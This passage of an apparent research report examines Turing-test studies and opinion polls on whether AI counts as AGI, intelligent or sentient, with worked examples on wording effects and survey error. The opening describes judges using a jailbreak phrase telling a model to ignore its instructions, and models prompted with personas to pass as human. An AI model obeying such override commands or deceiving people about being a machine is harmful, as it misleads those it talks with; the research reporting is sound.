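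The results for ELIZA show how strongly these assumptions can affect judgments. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o without a persona, although GPT-4o could write essays and computer programs and ELIZA can do little more than rephrase what people type. Some judges thought ELIZA was human because it was unlike the AI they knew, and one explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude."

Few judges used the most effective methods. Judges in 2026 were most accurate when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a command meant to override the model's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who thought of these tricks may simply have been better judges. Questions about human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least useful, perhaps because the models had been trained on so many descriptions of them.

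### Same model, different verdict

GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games without the persona instructions and 73% with them, although its knowledge and ability to reason were the same both times.

The persona works because it replaces the usual chatbot manner with one that judges associate with humans. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, so by default the chatbots write in full sentences, spell correctly, stay polite and try to answer everything, which people who have used ChatGPT recognise. The most successful prompt in the 2023 experiment told GPT-4 to type mostly in lower case, to use a word or two where a sentence wasn't needed, and to admit to being bad at maths. Instructions to make more spelling mistakes generally raised the pass rate. Across all the prompts, GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 50%, though the worst prompt was used in only 18 games.

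A low pass rate is poor evidence that a model lacks some ability, because the model may have failed by behaving like an assistant. GPT-4-Turbo's failure in New Zealand is hard to interpret for this reason. Temtsin and colleagues had told it to answer in formal language, and that style, rather than a lack of intelligence, may have revealed it as a machine.

A high pass rate is more informative, because a persona prompt can't give a system abilities it lacks. ELIZA follows fixed rules and couldn't act on such a prompt. To use one, a model has to understand the description, work out how the person described would answer an unexpected question, and stay consistent for the rest of the conversation.

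One could object that the credit belongs to the researchers who wrote the prompt. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They accept as significant that models failed when told only to convince the judge they were human. In 2026 Segersven and Henttonen avoided the problem by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to suggest a prompt. It suggested much the same style, including incomplete sentences, small hesitations and the habits of someone typing fast on a phone. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue, though they don't know how much it helped.

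### Is this a blind poll on humanlike intelligence?

A Turing test can reasonably be treated as a kind of opinion poll, and in some ways a better one than those in the previous sections. Judges don't need to know what "AGI" stands for. When YouGov asked Americans to compare AI with the average person, respondents had to imagine both, and those who believe that machines can't think could say so whatever the machines had done. A judge in a three-party test compares an actual person with an actual machine without knowing which is which, so a prejudice against machines can't determine the answer. The judge may also ask about anything. Turing thought that if people couldn't tell a machine from a human under these conditions, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent.

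Judges in these tests are asked which partner is human, so their answers may not show which one they consider more intelligent. A judge might decide that the partner who knows less is the human, even while thinking the other is more intelligent. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures humanlikeness. In 1950, asking which partner was human was close to asking which was more intelligent, because a lack of intelligence was the most obvious thing that would give a machine away. The two questions differ more now that computers do well at the mathematics and chess that Turing had in mind.

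The 73% figure for GPT-4.5 is a share of 254 games, so it would also be a mistake to report that 73% of people consider the model as intelligent as a human. A judge who picked GPT-4.5 thought she was talking to a person and was not expressing an opinion about the model. A low opinion of AI can even raise the pass rate. The Finnish judges who took slang for proof of a human did so because they believed a machine couldn't write it. Once people learn that it can, they may identify more machines, and the pass rate would then fall without any machine having become less capable.

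A perfect imitation of a person in a short chat would still leave much of what AGI is supposed to include untested. Todd's reasons for saying in early 2026 that AGI had not arrived concerned projects lasting several days and learning over weeks, which no judge can check in 15 minutes. Decades ago, the philosophers Ned Block and John Searle argued that no test of behaviour can establish intelligence, because intelligence depends on what produces the behaviour. Most researchers in the Copenhagen survey also said that no existing test measures intelligence.

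Jones and Bergen still count a pass as evidence, but they say it offers "probabilistic support" at best and should be considered alongside other evidence. They think the test complements ordinary benchmarks, which use fixed questions that a model may have seen in training, whereas a human judge can follow up on a weak answer. They also argue that tricks of style can't explain everything, because a machine that passes a three-party test has to seem more human than about half of the real people it meets. ELIZA's results partly support this, since being rude and unlike ChatGPT won it only about a quarter of its games. But judges tested knowledge or reasoning so seldom that a model could reach a 50% win rate without showing much of either.

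Segersven and Henttonen defend the test on different grounds. They regard fluent conversation as a considerable skill in itself, which people normally acquire only by living in a community. In an earlier Finnish study of people imitating each other, even Finnish Somalis who had grown up in the country found it hard to pass as members of the majority. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that the test measures cultural competence in a particular setting, and that a model may pass in one setting and fail in another. In a test among rock climbers, for instance, a language model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear.

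How much support a pass gives to the claim that a system is AGI can be put in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass if AGI) / P(pass if not AGI)

If 90% of systems that are AGI would pass, but only 10% of other systems would, a pass multiplies the odds that a system is AGI by nine. If 60% of the other systems would pass, it multiplies those odds by only 1.5. The definition of AGI largely determines which case applies. GPT-5 passed the 15-minute test but scored only 57% on the Hendrycks group's measure of AGI, and Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, passed too. By a standard as demanding as the Hendrycks group's, systems that fall well short of AGI can pass, so another pass would be weak evidence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would already count both models as AGI. By their standard, the systems that are not AGI are programs such as ELIZA, which judges usually recognize as machines, so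 a pass is fairly strong evidence.

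## How much do wording and definitions change the answers?

When a poll asks whether AGI already exists, the result depends on which definition each respondent has in mind and on whether they think AI meets it. A simple formula separates the two:

share saying yes = Σ *w*(*d*) × *p*(*d*)

Here *w*(*d*) is the share of respondents who use definition *d*, and *p*(*d*) is the share of that group who think AI meets it. The symbol Σ means to add up the products for all the definitions in use.

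Belief in AGI can appear to double between surveys when respondents change their definition of AGI but not their view of what AI can do. In a made-up example, 30% of respondents use an easy definition, such as "can talk about almost anything", and 90% of them think AI meets it. The other 70% use a hard definition, such as "can do every job", and only 5% of them think AI meets it. The share saying yes is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 30.5%. If 70% used the easy definition and 30% used the hard one, the share would rise to 64.5%.

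In this example, 40% of respondents switch definitions, and the share of people who think AI meets each definition differs by 85 points. Multiplying 40% by 85 points gives the 34-point rise. Definitions therefore matter most when AI clearly meets some popular ones and clearly fails others. In 2010, hardly anyone would have said a machine met either definition, so switching would have made little difference. GPT-5, however, met Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard for AGI but fell far short of the one in OpenAI's charter.

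You can't work out both parts of the formula from a single percentage. A result of 30.5% could also mean that everyone had the same definition in mind and 30.5% thought AI met it. Pollsters who supply a definition are trying to get everyone to use the same one, though some respondents will skim or ignore it.

### Every task, or every job?

The largest known effect of wording comes from forecasts by AI researchers. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each time, it asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task and others when machines would be able to do every job. The groups in this split-ballot experiment were random, so a large difference in their answers must come from the questions and not from who answered.

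In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define full automation of labour as existing when unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both definitions, they told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

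The researchers expected full automation of jobs to arrive decades after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But if a job is just a collection of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every job, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
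| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

These years are when the researchers' average forecast reached a 50% probability, not the answers of a median respondent. Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each researcher's pairs, then averaged the curves. In October 2023, 1,714 researchers answered the question about tasks and 774 answered the one about jobs.

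The two groups' questions differed in more than the definition. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The other group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. One set of questions produced much later dates than the other, but the experiment can't show how much of the gap came from the words "task" and "occupation".

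Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause. In a preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggested that respondents may have included physical work when thinking about jobs but not tasks. This explanation is somewhat weakened by the jobs that respondents expected to go last, because the top five categories included no manual trades. Computer and mathematical work was the most common, followed by science, healthcare, management and the arts. Another suggestion was that respondents overlooked the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone.

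A 69-year gap between forecasts doesn't imply a large gap in opinions about existing AI. A researcher who expected a milestone in 2047 and one who expected it in 2116 would both have said in 2023 that it had not arrived. The dates were also much closer for a 10% chance, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for full automation. The experiment is good evidence that experts can react very differently to two descriptions of nearly the same thing, but it doesn't show by how many percentage points wording would change answers about whether current AI is AGI.

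AI Impacts does not seem to have repeated the survey since 2023. In January 2026 its blog listed a reanalysis of the 2023 data and an explanation of its methods, but no new survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 results. The panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave its answers in April and May 2026, but it is a different group and was asked different questions, so its forecasts can't extend the AI Impacts series.

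### Changing the format but not the definition

AI Impacts also ran a cleaner experiment, in which everyone asked about HLMI saw the same definition. Half the researchers estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The first group's estimates implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years, compared with 17 years for the second group's.

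Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Using only one would have changed their well-known forecast from 2047 to about 2040 or 2057, depending on the format.

Answers about the risk of human extinction were also inconsistent. Some researchers were asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others were asked how likely this was to happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

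Estimates of small probabilities seem especially sensitive to question format. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the question gave examples of the odds of rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people and may be less affected by such examples, but the result is still a reason not to put much weight on the difference between, say, a 1% and a 0.1% chance that existing AI has experiences.

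Some changes of wording make no detectable difference. AI Impacts gave some researchers a definition of AI safety research with one extra example, on reducing bias, and their views on how much society should prioritise such research were almost the same as the other researchers'. In June 2018, GovAI had YouGov ask 2,000 American adults, randomly split into groups, whether "AI", "robots", or "AI and robots" required careful management. The differences between the groups' answers were too small to distinguish from zero.

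Overall, 82% of GovAI's respondents agreed that the technology needed careful management, and 6% disagreed. Replacing "AI" with "robots" could still change the answers to a question about intelligence, because people can want both a chatbot and a factory robot to be managed carefully, for different reasons, and think that only the chatbot is intelligent.

### The same people, asked in different ways

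In the 2023 wave of its AIMS survey of American adults, the Sentience Institute asked the same people several similar questions, so differences between the answers to those questions can't be due to differences between samples. The institute did not randomise the survey's wording.

When Anthis and colleagues asked survey respondents whether AI could ever be sentient, 38.2% said yes, 23.8% said no and 38.0% were not sure. Another question began "If you had to guess" and asked how many years it would take. Respondents could enter a number, say that AI was already sentient or say that it never would be, but they could not say that they were unsure. Only 10.0% said never.

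The share saying "never" fell by more than half when "not sure" was not an option, even though removing that option would normally push people into the remaining answers and raise the share. The phrase "how many years" may be responsible, because it implies that sentient AI is coming and only the date is in doubt. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% of the sample said AI could never be sentient and then either gave a date or said it already was.

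The share who thought AI was already sentient hardly changed between the question about years (20.0%) and the one that respondents could answer with yes, no or not sure (18.8%). The format mainly affected views about the future, perhaps because people who think a sentient machine already exists have a definite belief to report, while many others had not thought about the question before. Some people may also have switched in each direction and cancelled each other out.

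The same people put the chance of sentient AI within 100 years at 64.1% on average. A reporter could accurately use the survey to write either that fewer than four in ten Americans think AI could ever be sentient, or that the average American thinks it will probably happen within a century.

The AIMS supplement defined neither "AGI" nor "human-level AI". The median guess was two years until AGI and five until human-level AI, perhaps because "general" sounds less impressive than "human-level" to people unfamiliar with the term AGI.

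Adding one word can also change opinions about how to treat AI, though not consistently. In the 2023 supplement, 46.2% agreed that physically damaging robots or AIs without their consent is wrong. In the main survey a few months earlier, the statement was about "sentient" robots and AIs, and 65.1% agreed. But the word "sentient" raised support for campaigns against exploitation by only 2.8 points, which could be chance. The two surveys had different respondents from the same panels, so the comparison is weaker than a split-ballot experiment. Still, a real change of opinion in a few months probably would not have affected such similar statements so differently.

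### Yes or no, or how likely?

The AIMS result of 19% may be compatible with the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, at least for the public, although the two seem to conflict. In that survey, the median probability that AI had subjective experience in 2024 was 1% among researchers and 5% among the public.

A yes-or-no question counts the people above some threshold, and the median answer can be far below that threshold. Suppose 80 out of 100 people see a 5% chance that some AI is sentient, and the other 20 see a 60% chance. If people say yes when they think something is more likely than not, 20% will say yes, though the median probability is 5% and the mean is 16%. This example is hypothetical, but its "yes" share is almost the same as in AIMS, and its median and mean are the same as in Dreksler and colleagues' public sample.

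The surveys also differed in other ways, so the format can't be given all the credit for the gap between 5% and 19%:

| | AIMS, 2023 | Dreksler and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Sentience: positive and negative experiences | Subjective experience, pleasant or not |
| Answer | Yes, no or not sure | A probability, or years for given probabilities |
| Public sample | American adults from several commercial panels | American adults from Prolific |
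| Time of survey | April to May 2023 | May 2024 |

Some of these differences should have moved the results in opposite directions. Subjective experience is the broader property, so more people should accept that a machine has it. But Prolific users tend to be more sceptical about machine minds than members of the commercial panels. Nobody can tell from these two surveys how large each effect was.

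The question format also affects how unsure people are counted. AIMS let respondents say they were unsure, and 39.0% did. If asked for a probability, some of these people might answer 50% and others 0%. A yes-or-no question with no third option would force them all to guess.

### Agreeing with a statement, or choosing between several

Pollsters have known for decades that some people agree with almost anything. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, describes one of the best-known experiments on this. About 60% of one random group of Americans agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 57% of another agreed that social conditions were more to blame than individuals. At those rates, if everyone had responded to both statements, at least 17% would have agreed with both.

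Offering respondents an alternative can change which view the majority appears to hold. In an older Pew Research Center experiment, 55% agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but only 33% chose that statement when the alternative was diplomacy. The added option discourages people from agreeing automatically and also reminds them of something they might prefer.

Because of agreement bias, a poll that asks whether people agree that "AGI already exists" would probably produce a higher figure than one that asks them to choose between "AGI already exists" and "AGI does not exist yet". Nobody seems to have tested this with questions about AGI. Højer and colleagues' survey of researchers used an agree–disagree scale, but agreement bias is unlikely to explain much of its result, since only 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent and the bias would, if anything,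 have raised that figure.

Jones and Skiena (2024), in *Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence*, asked two samples of nearly 500 American adults, one in 2021 and one in 2023, whether they agreed or disagreed with statements about AGI. Respondents agreed that it was possible to build AGI, agreed more weakly that people should build it, and mostly disagreed that it should have the same rights as a human, so they were evidently not agreeing with everything. Agreement that AGI was possible rose between the two years. A steady tendency to agree with statements could have made agreement too high in both years, but it would not explain the rise.

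Asking respondents to choose among statements avoids this bias, but it limits them to opinions the pollster thought of. YouGov's robot tracker, for example, had no statement for people who thought robots and humans were equally intelligent. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel considered three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even the slow scenario included AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, so anyone who expected less progress had to pick "slow" as the closest match. A detailed scenario also does not ensure that people agree about whether existing AI fits it. One of the report's authors later mentioned that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, while critics thought it was very ambitious.

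The question was also indirect, because the panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. The average prediction for rapid progress was 23%. The institute at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the report after readers objected. A panellist who thought 23% of colleagues would choose "rapid" should answer 23%, whether they were 99% sure or only 51% sure.

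### Opinions about things people have never heard of

Todd estimates that about 10% of the public seemed to know what AGI stands for, which suggests that many respondents first encounter the term in the survey. Experiments on obscure and invented topics show how people tend to answer when a survey asks about something unfamiliar.

In the late 1970s, Schuman and Presser asked Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, real legislation that almost nobody had heard of. About 30% gave an opinion when the question did not mention the option of having none, compared with about 10% when it did. George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a Public Affairs Act that did not exist, and roughly a third gave an opinion (*Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, 1980).

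The respondents in these experiments were not necessarily lying, since Schuman and Presser found that people often guess what an unfamiliar name refers to and give an opinion based on that guess. Someone who has never heard of artificial general intelligence can likewise make up a definition from what they know about AI and what "general" suggests to them, and a slightly different question could lead them to make up another.

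An explicit "don't know" option also matters for familiar subjects. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, it typically raised the share of people without an opinion by 20 to 25 percentage points. The effect on a question about AGI could be larger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of respondents understand the term and split evenly between yes and no. The other 80% have no real opinion, but when forced to answer, 60% of them say yes because the question mentions impressive new technology. In total, 58% of respondents would say AGI exists. If three-quarters of the people without an opinion chose "don't know" instead, 22% of respondents would say yes, 18% no and 60% "don't know".

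Morning Consult's 2023 poll had no "don't know" option, so some of the 70% who said existing tools were capable of achieving AGI were probably guessing. We can't estimate how many from Schuman and Presser's classic experiments, because their interviewers did not explain the trade act they asked about, whereas Morning Consult explained AGI first.

Nearly everyone has heard the word "AI", but people can misunderstand it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey of 250 people to find a definition that worked, after earlier research showed that the public had a poor grasp of what AI is. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter article based on AI-assisted interviews with 500 American adults, argues that this confusion explains why two 2025 polls seemed to disagree. Ipsos asked whether products and services that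 use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and Americans were almost evenly split. Pew asked about concern and excitement, and far more were concerned than excited. Some respondents may have pictured a phone app in one poll and a threat to society in the other. But people can think a product is useful on balance and still worry about it, so the two results may not need this explanation.

### One label for several milestones

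Comparing separate surveys is even riskier when they use the same term for different things. Researchers have defined "high-level machine intelligence", for example, in several ways.

| Survey | Respondents | What machines must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | AI experts | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical person | 50% chance by 2040–2050 |
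| GovAI, 2018 | American adults | Almost all economically relevant tasks, better than the median person at each | 54% chance by 2028 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 50% chance by 2047 |

The forecast in the top row comes from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Its milestone is much easier to reach than AI Impacts', since it requires only typical human performance in "most" professions. Yet researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave a date within the same range. Ten years of progress and a different group of respondents could easily have hidden any effect of the harder definition.

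Even specialists confuse these definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation, but gives Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI instead of the one AI Impacts used. A reader would think the researchers expected full automation 69 years after machines reached typical human performance in most professions, which is much less surprising than a 69-year gap between all tasks and all jobs.

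In the years before ChatGPT, the public expected HLMI much sooner than experts did. Using AI Impacts' averaging method, GovAI calculated that Americans surveyed in 2018 expected a 50% chance of HLMI by 2026, compared with 2061 for researchers surveyed in 2016. GovAI's definition of HLMI was easier to meet, but GovAI argued that this probably did not explain the gap.

One of GovAI's reasons was that the difference seemed too large to come from a definition. This is hard to accept, because the difference was 35 years, and in 2016 the gap between researchers' answers to AI Impacts' questions about tasks and jobs was more than twice as large. GovAI's other reason was that a pilot survey from July 2017 had used a different definition and also produced early forecasts. The median respondent in the pilot gave a 44% chance that "human-level AI", which could do tasks or make decisions as successfully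 as the average person, would exist by 2027. But that definition is no harder to meet than the one GovAI used in 2018, so the pilot can't show that the public would have been just as optimistic about machines that outperform everyone at every task.

The pilot also shows that a definition that sounds easier does not always get a more optimistic answer. People gave "as successfully as the average human" a 44% probability, but gave the harder-sounding "better than the median human at each task" 54% over the same ten-year period. GovAI recruited the pilot's respondents through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, which may account for the difference, but it is impossible to tell without random assignment.

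### No split-ballot test of AGI definitions

No known published experiment has given randomly assigned groups different definitions of AGI and asked whether current AI meets them. The closest experiments varied something other than the definition. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for example, describes an experiment with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most of them read articles about either an LLM or a recommendation system, written with or without language that described the system as human-like, and answered questions about AI before and after. This tests how descriptions of AI affect opinions, not how definitions of AGI do.

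The best available substitute is YouGov's July 2026 poll, which changed only the human that AI was compared with. AI led the average toddler by 45 points, the average person by 4 and the average professor by 1. The choice of standard can therefore have a large effect on judgments of the same technology, but moving from the average person to the average professor made little difference.

YouGov's respondents judged all these people in one survey, so they could see the contrast and may have adjusted their answers because of it. Random groups that each saw only one comparison might have differed less. The 34-point swing in the invented example is plausible for definitions as far apart as "can talk about almost anything" and "can do every job", but no one has measured how much real definitions of AGI would change poll results.

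## Who is more likely to say yes?

In the Copenhagen survey of researchers, conducted in the winter of 2024–25, students were far more willing than senior researchers to call current LLM-based systems intelligent. Højer and colleagues report that about 56% of students and 48% of postdocs agreed that the systems were intelligent, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Everyone answered the same question within about two months, so neither its wording nor progress in AI can explain much of the gap.

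These shares fit the overall figure of 29% only if students and postdocs were a fairly small part of the sample or another group was very sceptical. If everyone else agreed at the same rate as senior researchers (23%), students and postdocs made up 18% to 24% of respondents. Their share could have been larger if junior staff, a separate category in the questionnaire, were more sceptical than senior researchers.

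The 29% therefore depends partly on who replied. If students and postdocs had made up half the sample, and everyone else had answered like the senior researchers, between 36% and 40% would have agreed.

Students and senior researchers chose much the same criteria for intelligence, so they probably differ more in their opinion of LLMs than in what they mean by the word. There were small exceptions. Students were less likely to count interaction with an environment, and postdocs were less likely to count embodiment, so each group had one fewer reason to deny that a chatbot is intelligent. But these differences may be due to chance. Højer and colleagues compared 13 criteria across career stages, fields and occupations, and three of the 39 comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, when about two would be expected by chance.

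Senior researchers may distrust the latest claims about thinking machines because they have seen so many earlier ones fail. Students may use chatbots more, or may have entered the field because LLMs impressed them. A single survey can't separate these explanations, or show whether today's students will become more sceptical as they get older. Career stage made no significant difference to answers about whether future systems of a similar kind will be intelligent.

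### Fields and research goals

Answers also varied by field.

| Primary field | Current systems are intelligent |
|---|---|
| Human–computer interaction (8 people) | 60% |
| Cognitive science | 45% |
| Computational social science | 45% |
| Artificial intelligence | 27% |
| Computational linguistics | 14% |
| All respondents | 29% |

The top row is very weak evidence because the group had only eight people, so one person changing their answer would move the result by 12.5 points. The questionnaire offered 15 fields to about 300 people, so the average group had only 20 members, and even a random sample of 20 has a margin of error of about 20 points. People in the "artificial intelligence" category were only 2 points below the overall average, though Højer and colleagues describe them as among the most sceptical.

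To measure how closely answers go with a characteristic such as field, Højer and colleagues use Cramér's V. It is 0 when every group answers alike and 1 when the association is as strong as it can be:

V = √(χ² / (*n* × (*k* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of respondents, and *k* is the number of groups or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. To calculate χ² (chi-squared), you first work out how many people in each group would be expected to give each answer if the groups did not differ. For each group and answer, you then square the difference between the expected and actual numbers and divide it by the expected number. χ² is the sum of the results.

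Suppose 50 of 300 researchers want to build intelligent systems, and 25 of them (50%) call LLMs intelligent, compared with 62 of the other 250 (about 25%). Overall, 87 of the 300, or 29%, say yes. If the groups did not differ, 29% of the 50, or 14.5 people, would have said yes. The actual number is 10.5 higher. Putting this difference and the matching ones for the other three counts (yes and no answers in each group) into the formula gives a V of 0.21. A V that sounds small can therefore reflect a gap of 25 percentage points.

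In the real survey, the association between calling current systems intelligent and wanting to build intelligent technology was almost the same, at 0.208. 16.2% of respondents chose that goal. The real gap in agreement may have been smaller than 25 points, because respondents had four possible answers and some of the association could come from how strongly they agreed or disagreed.

V was 0.164 for career stage and 0.270 for field. Field looks like the strongest influence, but V tends to be higher when there are many small groups. With 15 fields and 300 people, chance alone would typically produce a V of about 0.2. Højer and colleagues report only a 0.1% probability that chance would produce an association this strong, so field probably matters, though less than 0.270 suggests.

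These results don't show that wanting to build intelligent machines makes people see intelligence in existing ones. Researchers might adopt the goal because LLMs convinced them it was achievable. They might also have a low standard for intelligence, which would affect both answers because the goal on the questionnaire was to create technology "that qualifies for my notion of 'intelligence'". Someone who thinks a good chatbot qualifies can easily say that current systems are intelligent and that the aim is to build more of them. People who reject the concept altogether, as a few respondents did, will probably say neither.

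The 21.8% of respondents who study or criticise technology's effects on society and the environment were more likely than others to strongly disagree that current systems are intelligent (V = 0.248). Scepticism about AI may lead people to criticise it, or critics may avoid calling it intelligent because the word helps companies sell it.

### AI use, party and age

Heavy users rated AI more highly in YouGov's July 2026 poll. Using it may have impressed them, or they may have used it because they already thought highly of it.

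For most of the public figures in the same YouGov poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that AI thinks better than that person. The exceptions were Donald Trump, JD Vance and Elon Musk, for whom Democrats were more likely to say so. More Republicans answered "better" than "worse" for every figure except Musk, and more Democrats answered "better" than "worse" for every figure except Barack Obama, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Bill Gates. Some of these answers plainly reflect what respondents think of the politician.

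Republicans also use AI more and are more hopeful about its effects on society, which could explain why they rated it above most of the others. Comparing Republicans and Democrats who use AI equally often would help, but the groups would be small. Each party accounts for about 350 of the poll's 1,110 respondents, so a difference between the parties already has a margin of error of about 7 points.

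Our World in Data's *Robots smarter than humans now* (2026) breaks down the results of YouGov's American robot tracker by sex and by four age groups. Each age group has roughly 250 people per wave. If about 20% of respondents think that most robots are already more intelligent than humans, two age groups have to differ by about 7 points, and men and women by about 5, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

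YouGov found a gap of about that size in its older British poll. There, 26% of young people thought robots had already overtaken humans in intelligence, compared with 18% of those aged 55 and over. Another 48% of young people thought robots would do so in the future.

The Sentience Institute's AIMS survey scores how much of a mind people see in AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Pauketat and colleagues found that in the 2024 data, people who often read or watched things about AI and robots tended to give higher scores. A high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone would say sentient AI exists, because a person can believe that a machine thinks a great deal but has no feelings.

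### When experts and the public get the same question

The 29% of researchers who called LLMs intelligent and the 58% of Americans who said AI could think at least as well as the average person were answering different questions, 18 months apart, about different systems. The gap between the two figures is therefore not good evidence that experts are less likely than the public to say yes.

Dreksler and colleagues asked both groups the same question about subjective experience, which allows a fairer comparison. The experts were more sceptical, with a median of 1% against the public's 5%.

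Experts are not more sceptical than the public about AI in general. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts about AI's effects over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that 73% of the experts but only 23% of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs, and 84% and 44% expected a positive effect on medical care. The report also summarises forecasts from the LEAP panel and the general public. On questions about what AI will be able to do, the two groups gave similar answers only 9% of the time, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases.

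An expert can, without contradiction, expect rapid progress, hope for good results and think that today's systems feel nothing. These comparisons can't show whether experts or the public are more likely to say that AGI already exists, because nobody seems to have asked both groups that question.

### The same questions on two panels

The public's answers also depend on where pollsters recruit respondents. In late 2024, the Sentience Institute compared its usual AIMS sample with one from Prolific. It found that 17% of the usual sample and 11% of the Prolific users said that some existing AI was sentient, a gap about twice as large as chance could easily produce.

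The Prolific users were more likely than the usual sample to think sentient AI was possible (41% compared with 35%), but less likely to think it already existed.

The institute had used Prolific's "representative sample" option, which sets quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and ethnicity. Even so, only 6% of the Prolific users reported a household income of $100,000 or more, compared with 47% of the usual sample, and 36% were non-religious, compared with 22%. Answers to 82% of the AIMS questions differed significantly between the samples, even after weighting.

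Pauketat and colleagues found that adjusting for the differences they had measured between the two samples widened the gap in how much of a mind people see in AI. Scores averaged 45.6 in the usual sample and 40.6 on Prolific, and the 5-point gap grew to about 7 after the adjustment. Prolific users, for example, read and watched more about AI, which normally goes with seeing more of a mind in it, yet they saw less. The two groups must also differ in some way that the institute did not measure, perhaps in how many academic surveys they have taken.

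The usual sample matches the census more closely, so in theory it is the better guide to American opinion. But neither result can be checked directly, because no census asks about belief in sentient AI.

### Respondents who have been to space

Some people on opt-in panels click through as many surveys as they can for the small rewards, without trying to answer truthfully. In November 2024, Pew tested how common such respondents are by giving 11,114 American opt-in respondents four trap questions to which virtually nobody could honestly answer yes (Mercer, 2026, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*).

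| Claim | Said yes |
|---|---|
| Has visited the International Space Station | 10% |
| Received payments in 2023 from a federal agency that closed in 1920 | 9% |
| Has served on a Polar-class icebreaker | 8% |
| Uses Fizzypress, an invented social network | 6% |
| At least one of these | 18% |

Many of these people seem to say yes to almost anything. Before screening, 7% of the sample answered yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes-no questions. After Mercer removed everyone who had failed a trap question, only 1% of the rest did. Insincere respondents also tend to pick answers near the top of a list. Across 13 questions, moving an answer to the top raised its share by an average of 7 points before the same screening and 3 points after it.

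Insincere answers distort a poll most when the belief it measures is rare. Suppose 1,000 people take a poll on whether AGI already exists, and 900 of them answer sincerely. If 5% of the sincere respondents say yes, that is 45 people. If 60 of the 100 insincere respondents also say yes, the poll will report 10.5%, more than double the rate among sincere respondents, and most of the yes answers will be insincere. If 58% of the sincere respondents had said yes, the same 100 insincere ones would have changed the result only to 58.2%.

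The error from insincere respondents is *b* × (*y* − *p*), where *b* is their share of all respondents, *y* is the share of them who say yes, and *p* is the share of sincere respondents who say yes. It is close to zero when *p* is close to *y* and grows as the belief becomes rarer, which helps explain why opt-in polls can do well on close elections and badly on fringe opinions.

Insincere respondents can also make groups appear to differ when they don't. In the example, suppose 200 of the sincere respondents are under 30, and half of the insincere ones claim to be. If sincere people of all ages are equally likely to say yes, 10 of the 200 will, along with 30 of the 50 insincere respondents who claim to be under 30. The poll will then show that 16% of under-30s believe AGI exists, compared with 9% of everyone else.

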